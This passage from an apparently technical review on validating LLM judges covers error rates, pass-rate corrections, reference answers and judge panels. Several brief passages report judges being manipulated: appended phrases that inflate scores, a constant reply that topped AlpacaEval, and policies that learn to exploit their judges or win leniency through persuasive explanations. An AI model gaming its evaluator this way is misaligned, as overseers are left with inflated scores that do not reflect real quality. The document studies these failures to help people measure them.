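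P(A beats B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

The three answers in the circle would get equal strengths, which fairly summarizes their records. But *TAME* points out that a program that keeps whichever answer wins the latest comparison could replace A with B, B with C and C with A forever, without any improvement.

### When scores are easier to inflate

In *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024) found that adding short phrases to a text could push its pointwise scores from small, older judges close to the maximum, but had much less effect on the judges' comparisons between texts.

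This doesn't conflict with the tone experiments, which used a different manipulation. A confident rewrite is still a normal answer, and its tone stands out beside a plainer one. In a comparison, an odd phrase that raises a lone text's score must also make the judge prefer that text to another, which Raina and colleagues suggest is harder. Comparison still isn't a reliable defence, because the constant reply that topped AlpacaEval won through comparisons, and policies trained on pairwise judges have learned to exploit those judges.

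### Choosing a format for the purpose

The case for comparison is strongest in ranking models. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, points out that adding questions to a benchmark averages out the luck of which questions it contains, but not a judge's leaning towards particular models. With one judge, the reliability of a ranking therefore can't exceed

variance between models / (variance between models + variance from the judge's leanings)

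For current judges using a general 0–5 rubric, this ceiling was between 0.80 and 0.93, depending on the benchmark. For comparisons with a fixed baseline, it was 0.986 (uncertainty range 0.934 to 1), but that figure rests on only 11 models, so the true advantage over the best pointwise results may be small. Models also won 8.6 percentage points more often when their answer came first. That is larger than the median improvement of 7.0 points in 53 published win-rate comparisons, so it is essential to run each comparison in both orders.

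Comparing answers to pick the best one helps most when there are two candidates, and the evidence is mixed when there are more. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) lets the judge return "no preference", because forcing a choice between equally good or bad answers adds noise.

Comparing two answers doesn't show whether either should pass, since the better one may still be inadequate. *SoK* (2026), a review of legal grading, describes an experiment in which practising lawyers graded answers written at three quality levels. Their comparisons recovered the order of the levels almost perfectly, while their rubric scores barely did. The review still concludes that comparison, as currently used, suits leaderboards better than exams. The three levels differed in every respect, whereas real answers often differ in which issues they cover, which graders can record with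 a rubric.

There is less evidence on training. *TrustJudge* used judges' scores to choose training examples for Llama 3.1 8B. The trained model won 24.2% of its AlpacaEval 2 comparisons when the scores were expected values on a 100-point scale, and 20.9% when they were ordinary 5-point ratings. This result favours finer scores over coarser ones, but the experiment didn't test judging by scores against judging by comparisons.

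| Purpose | Format the evidence favours | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking models | Comparisons in both orders, against several rivals | Tone or position decides close contests |
| Picking the best answer | Comparison for two answers; for more, whichever format does better in a trial | An arbitrary choice between similar answers |
| Passing or failing against a standard | A label or score for each answer, with a reference answer or rubric | A lenient judge passes bad answers |
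| Training | Labels against a reference answer where one exists; otherwise fine-grained scores, on limited evidence | The policy learns whatever the judge wrongly rewards |

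## How should a judge be checked before its verdicts are used?

High accuracy on a public benchmark is weak evidence that a judge will grade a particular product's outputs well. A developer can find out by testing the judge on those outputs, in seven steps:

1. Decide what the verdicts are for, such as blocking bad answers or choosing between two models. A judge can be good enough for one purpose and useless for another.
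2. Run the tests that need no human labels. Swap any cues the judge will see, make trivial changes to its prompt, and include candidates whose grade is obvious. A judge that fails here isn't worth the cost of labelling.
3. Have people label a random sample of the outputs that the judge will grade, because its error rates may differ on other material.
4. Use some of the labels to improve the judge's prompt and keep the rest for measuring its errors. A prompt tuned on a set of labels will look too good on that set.
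5. Measure errors on good and bad candidates separately, since one accuracy figure can hide a judge that accepts nearly everything.
6. Check that the verdicts lead to the same decision as the human labels would.
7. Repeat the tests with new labels when the graded model, the judge or the prompt changes, because any of these can change the error rates.

*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* adds typos, line breaks and synonyms to the judge's prompt, and compares the judge with people only if its scores stay consistent. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public law exams, gives its judges three control answers for each case: the reference solution, the solution to another case and a restatement of the facts. A sound judge should score the reference solution near the top of the scale and the other two near the bottom.

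### Labels from the answers to be graded

*RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared four judges on 224 real exam answers by high-school students and 224 solutions to the same problems by language models posing as students. All four did worse on the real answers. Gemini 3 Pro's mark differed from the expert's by at least two points on 28.7% of the real answers but only 12.8% of the synthetic ones. Poor handwriting or a vague rubric can't explain much of this, because two people marking 50 of the real answers never differed by two points. A developer who tested a tutoring product's judge on synthetic answers would badly underestimate its errors.

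A judge can also agree well with humans on average but fail on one group. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), a judge labelled refusals in six languages, and native speakers checked 320 of its labels in each Indian language. Agreement (kappa) was 0.85 to 0.91 in most of the Indian languages but 0.56 in Telugu, where four prompts accounted for 46 of the 68 disagreements.

*FormBharo* (2026), which describes a voice agent for filling in forms in rural India, shows why some human-labelled cases should be kept out of prompt revision. The agent's developers ran their judges on 50 test cases and revised the judges' prompts until every judge matched the human label on all 50. This is a sensible way to find faults in a prompt, but it gives no estimate of accuracy on new cases, because the developers had fitted the prompts to those 50. Even 50 fresh cases without an error would not rule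 out a true error rate of about 6%.

### Errors on good and bad answers

A judge's *sensitivity* is the share of good candidates it accepts, and its *specificity* is the share of bad ones it rejects. Specificity equals 1 minus the false-positive rate.

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) measured how often 14 judges accepted valid feedback and rejected invalid feedback on faulty student programs. (This is not the Jain group at Google DeepMind.) Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge with rates of exactly 96% and 25% would be right 0.925 × 0.96 + 0.075 × 0.25 ≈ 91% of the time, slightly less often than a judge that accepted everything (92.5%).

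The judge in *Beyond Case Law* (2026), which graded answers to legal questions, had the opposite fault: it was more likely to reject a right answer than to accept a wrong one. It accepted 85% of the right answers and rejected 97% of the wrong ones. It agreed with people on 88% of answers, a little less than the programming judges did, but it would be far better at keeping bad answers out.

Even separate error rates don't show whether a judge's grades will lead to the right decision. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) checked whether judges' grades led to the same choice between methods as human grades. They did when the researchers pooled all the answers, but not always for a particular question set and answering model. Shuffling one judge's errors among comparable answers usually removed its wrong choice, so it mattered which answers the judge misgraded as well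 as how many. The test should therefore match the judge's intended use. A judge that will pick the best of several answers needs a good within-prompt correlation, and one that will supply rewards needs an exposure audit on the policy's own outputs.

### Correcting a pass rate

Suppose a judge passes 70% of a model's answers. Some of those are bad answers that it wrongly accepted, and it has also rejected some good ones:

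observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Rearranging this gives the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a judge accepts 70% of answers and has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.6, the true share of good answers is (0.7 + 0.6 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.6 − 1) = 0.3 / 0.5 = 60%. Out of 1,000 answers, the judge accepts 540 of the 600 good ones and 160 of the 400 bad ones, for a total of 700.

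Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for disease screening. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, applied it to LLM judges and added a confidence interval. (This is not the Lee group that planted wrong reference answers.) The interval has to allow for uncertainty about the judge's error rates as well as the pass rate. Without small-sample adjustments, the standard error is

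√[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × b(1 − b)/m₀ + t² × g(1 − g)/m₁ ] / (g + b − 1)

Here p is the observed pass rate on n answers, t is the corrected rate, g is sensitivity and b is specificity. People have labelled m₀ bad answers and m₁ good ones. With 1,000 graded answers and 100 labels of each kind, the corrected rate in the example has a standard error of 6 percentage points, so its 95% interval runs from about 48% to 72%. An interval based only on the raw verdicts would be much narrower, from 67% to 73%, but would exclude the true rate.

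The denominator, g + b − 1, is called *Youden's J*. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts good and bad answers equally often. In the example, J is 0.5, so dividing by it doubles any error in the numerator.

Correcting a mediocre judge therefore takes many human labels. To narrow the interval to 5 points either side, the developer in the example would need about 870 labels, even with unlimited verdicts from the judge. The developer could estimate the pass rate just as precisely by ignoring the judge and having people label about 370 answers. Lee and colleagues prove that when sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% before the corrected judge can beat human labels alone. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met the corresponding condition for its own error rates, though GPT-4.1 mini did on AlpacaEval.

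A newer method, *prediction-powered inference*, uses the human labels and the judge's verdicts together:

estimate = human pass rate on the labelled answers + λ × (judge's pass rate on all answers − judge's pass rate on the labelled answers)

Suppose people pass 58% of 200 labelled answers, while the judge passes 68% of those and 70% of all the answers. The labelled sample seems slightly worse than the rest, so the estimated human pass rate for all the answers should be a little above 58%. The judge's 2-point difference is multiplied by a weight, λ, before it is added to the 58%. The best λ for the judge in this example is about 0.57, which gives 58 + 0.57 × 2 ≈ 59%. If the judge is useless, λ falls to 0 and the estimate uses only the human labels.

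*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) finds that the newer of the two approaches gives more precise estimates, especially with poor judges. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) tested that approach on real judge data and found that its intervals contained the true value about as often as they should, or more often. The labelled answers must resemble the graded ones. Lee and colleagues show that the estimate becomes biased if the share of good answers differs between the two sets. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adds that an ordinary interval is valid only for a sample size fixed in advance, so a developer shouldn't keep adding labels until the result looks good.

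### When the correction makes things worse

Suppose the developer in the example trains the model further. Its answers are no better, but they now come with persuasive explanations that make the judge more lenient. Sensitivity rises to 0.95 and specificity falls to 0.5, so the judge passes 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 77% of answers. Correcting this with the old error rates gives (0.77 + 0.6 − 1) / 0.5 = 74%, but the true rate is still 60%. The raw pass rate has risen by 7 points and the corrected rate by 14, with no improvement in the answers. The developer needs new labels to measure the judge's new error rates and bring the estimate back to 60%.

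*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found the same failure in real data. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered exam questions in two subjects, and Mistral Large judged their answers. The table gives Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points. The third column uses one set of error rates for both models, and the last uses prediction-powered inference with separate labels for each.

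| Subject | True lead | Raw verdicts | Shared correction | Separate labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |
| Mathematics | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |

In biology, the judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. The shared correction turned a small lead for Gemma into a large deficit, with an interval from −49 to −19 that made the wrong result look certain. Using separate labels gave the right direction, but that interval also missed the true lead.

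The mathematics result is more worrying because a routine check would have missed the error. The two values of J, 0.40 and 0.52, were close enough that the difference could be chance, yet the shared correction gave Qwen a clear lead when the two models were nearly tied. Fiedler therefore treats J, and the difference in J between models, as warning signs, which can reveal a problem but cannot rule one out.

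A judge's error rates on some models sometimes hold for others. Jain and colleagues assumed that each judge's error rates were the same for every model and estimated them from five models with human labels. Their largest error in estimating a model's pass rate was 1.2 points. But a developer can't tell whether the rates will hold for a new model without labelling some of that model's answers.

### When a reference answer helps

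Correction can improve the average of a judge's verdicts, but it can't fix individual ones. A reference answer can fix individual verdicts if the task has one right answer and the reference is correct.

*LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* (Kranti and Vajjala, 2026) recommends comparing a judge's verdicts with and without reference answers on a sample before relying on the judge without them. Kranti and Vajjala tested judges in three languages and found that they tended to accept wrong answers when they had no reference answer. Adding one reversed up to 85% of the verdicts in some settings, and the changed verdicts mostly agreed with human labels where these were available.

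The source of the reference matters a great deal. For Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, financial professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, then helped grade 1,200 responses by language models. When GPT-4o compared answers using its own answer as the reference, its kappa with the experts was only 0.16 on questions that it couldn't answer. Across the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the type of reference had these effects on agreement:

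| Reference given to the judge | Kappa with experts |
|---|---|
| Written by a person | 0.69 |
| Written by GPT-4o and verified | 0.61 |
| From an unrelated question | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Deliberately wrong | 0.21 |

With human reference answers, the small Qwen 2.5 7B could outperform GPT-4o as a judge without them. Experts took about an hour to write and check each finance question and its reference, but unchecked references are risky. Krumdick and colleagues found a wrong answer or faulty reasoning in 15 of the 40 references that GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench's mathematics and reasoning questions.

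A reference can be correct but incomplete. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, judging 624 answers against references led to 5 mistaken acceptances and 66 mistaken rejections, mostly because the references left out acceptable answers. A match was therefore good evidence that an answer was right, but a mismatch needed a second check. Judges may also ignore a reference that conflicts with what they learned in training. Lee and colleagues tested this with deliberately wrong references and found that common changes to the prompt didn't solve the problem.

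For open-ended work, the source material is usually more useful to a judge than a reference answer. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives the example of a user who asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The system replied that the passages it had found didn't give a cost. A judge given only this reply found no fault in it all three times. When the judge was also given the passages, it pointed to one that listed a price of $100 to $300 per square foot.

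They also tested how well three judges checked claims against documents, with and without access to the documents. The score was the average of the share of bad claims flagged and the share of good claims not flagged, so chance is 0.5. The judges scored 0.57 to 0.59 without the documents and 0.78 to 0.80 with them. The documents made far more difference than the choice of judge, even though the most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest. On news summaries, adding a correct reference summary alongside the article removed 82% of the precision gained from the article. Many different summaries are acceptable, so a difference from the reference is often not an error.

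### Panels of judges

Several judges voting together should be more accurate than one, as long as they make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families. They judged how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other, and the correct label was the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is

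effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. On the main dataset r was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 votes. At that correlation, no number of extra judges could raise the figure above 1 / 0.391 ≈ 2.6.

The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Even unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time. People often disagree about such sentences, so the correct labels here are debatable. But the panel was also worth about two votes on RewardBench's answer pairs.

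Judges from one family are even less independent. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 in juries of Qwen3 models, so using five of them would add almost nothing to using one. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the median of three LLM judges never beat the best of the three. The median also repeated 73 of the 84 mistakes that a typed decision model, a completely different kind of judge, had made with high confidence.

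Other results favour panels. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, panels had less bias than the average single judge, and even less when the judges' prompts and scales also varied. This is compatible with Kohli's findings, because a panel can beat its average member and still lose to its best one. Kohli also picked the best judge using the same items it was scored on, which inflates that judge's score. A panel is therefore a reasonable choice for a developer who doesn't know which judge is best. With human labels, the developer could identify the best judge, which alone may be as good as a panel and cheaper.

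A panel's voting rule also matters when all the judges share a bias. Jain and colleagues' 14 judges were so lenient that a majority vote caught only 19% of invalid feedback. Rejecting feedback when at least four judges rejected it raised this to 31% and still accepted 95.5% of valid feedback, but Jain and colleagues needed human labels to choose that threshold.

### Why agreement among judges is not validity

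A majority vote among judges moderates the strictest and most lenient ones, but it can't show which judge's pass rate is closest to the truth. Researchers sometimes cite agreement among judges as support for their verdicts. In *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), three judges passed 63.5%, 53.6% and 41.7% of the same outputs. The paper treats their majority verdict as a stable measurement, partly because they agreed on most individual points.

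In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues had three senior law students and three LLM judges rate how thoroughly GPT-5.4 handled each step of its analysis of free-speech cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The judges agreed with one another far more than the students did, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.41 against 0.09, but each judge's ratings had a rank correlation of only 0.16 to 0.33 with the students' average. Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges are reliable but not a valid substitute for people.

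The low correlations are weaker evidence against the judges than they seem. Most of the students' ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5, and the ratings were within one point of each other 87% of the time. When ratings vary so little, small disagreements are enough to make alpha very low. These disagreements also make the students' average a poor standard. By a rough calculation, even a perfect judge would correlate with that average at only about 0.5. The judges and students also ranked the three prompts given to GPT-5.4 in the same order. So the judges may have been better than the correlations suggest, but the judges' agreement with one another can't establish that.

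The Telugu labels are a clearer case. The native speaker agreed with the first LLM judge at a kappa of 0.56. A second LLM judge agreed with the first at a kappa of at least 0.86 in every language, including Telugu, so comparing the two judges would not have revealed the lower agreement with the native speaker.

LLM judges' shared habits can also hide a real dispute about the grading standard. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three human examiners gave scores of 1, 7 and 8 to the same Thai bar exam answer, while three LLM judges gave it 5.5, 6 and 5.5. The examiner who gave it 1 thought it had left out the decisive legal provision. The LLM judges also noticed the omission, but treated the reasoning as acceptable. The people who set the exam should decide how heavily to penalize the omission, because the LLM judges' close agreement doesn't settle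 that question.

### What a published result should disclose

Fiedler's reporting checklist covers corrections, error rates and uncertainty. The evidence on prompts, references and panels adds a few more items. A published result should give:

- the judge's exact version, its full prompt and any reference or source material it received
- the raw result and any corrected one, with the method of correction
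- the number of human labels, who provided them, how well those people agreed and whether any of the labels helped to tune the prompt
- sensitivity, specificity and J, with confidence intervals
- for a comparison of models, whether each had its own labels, and the difference in J between them
- a confidence interval for the result, with the sources of uncertainty it covers
- for a panel, each judge's separate result and the voting rule

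*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge to decide whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made similar points, then corrected the totals for 65,704 pairs using estimates of the judge's error rates. It reports a sensitivity of 0.871 from 70 labelled pairs and a specificity of 0.968 from 94, and its intervals allow for uncertainty in both estimates. It also discloses that the labelled set had no pairs in which people wrote both comments, so applying the same error rates to those pairs is an untested assumption.

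If the error rates look bad, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of picking the correction that gives the most favourable result. For the biology questions, that would have meant reporting that this judge's verdicts could not establish which model was better.
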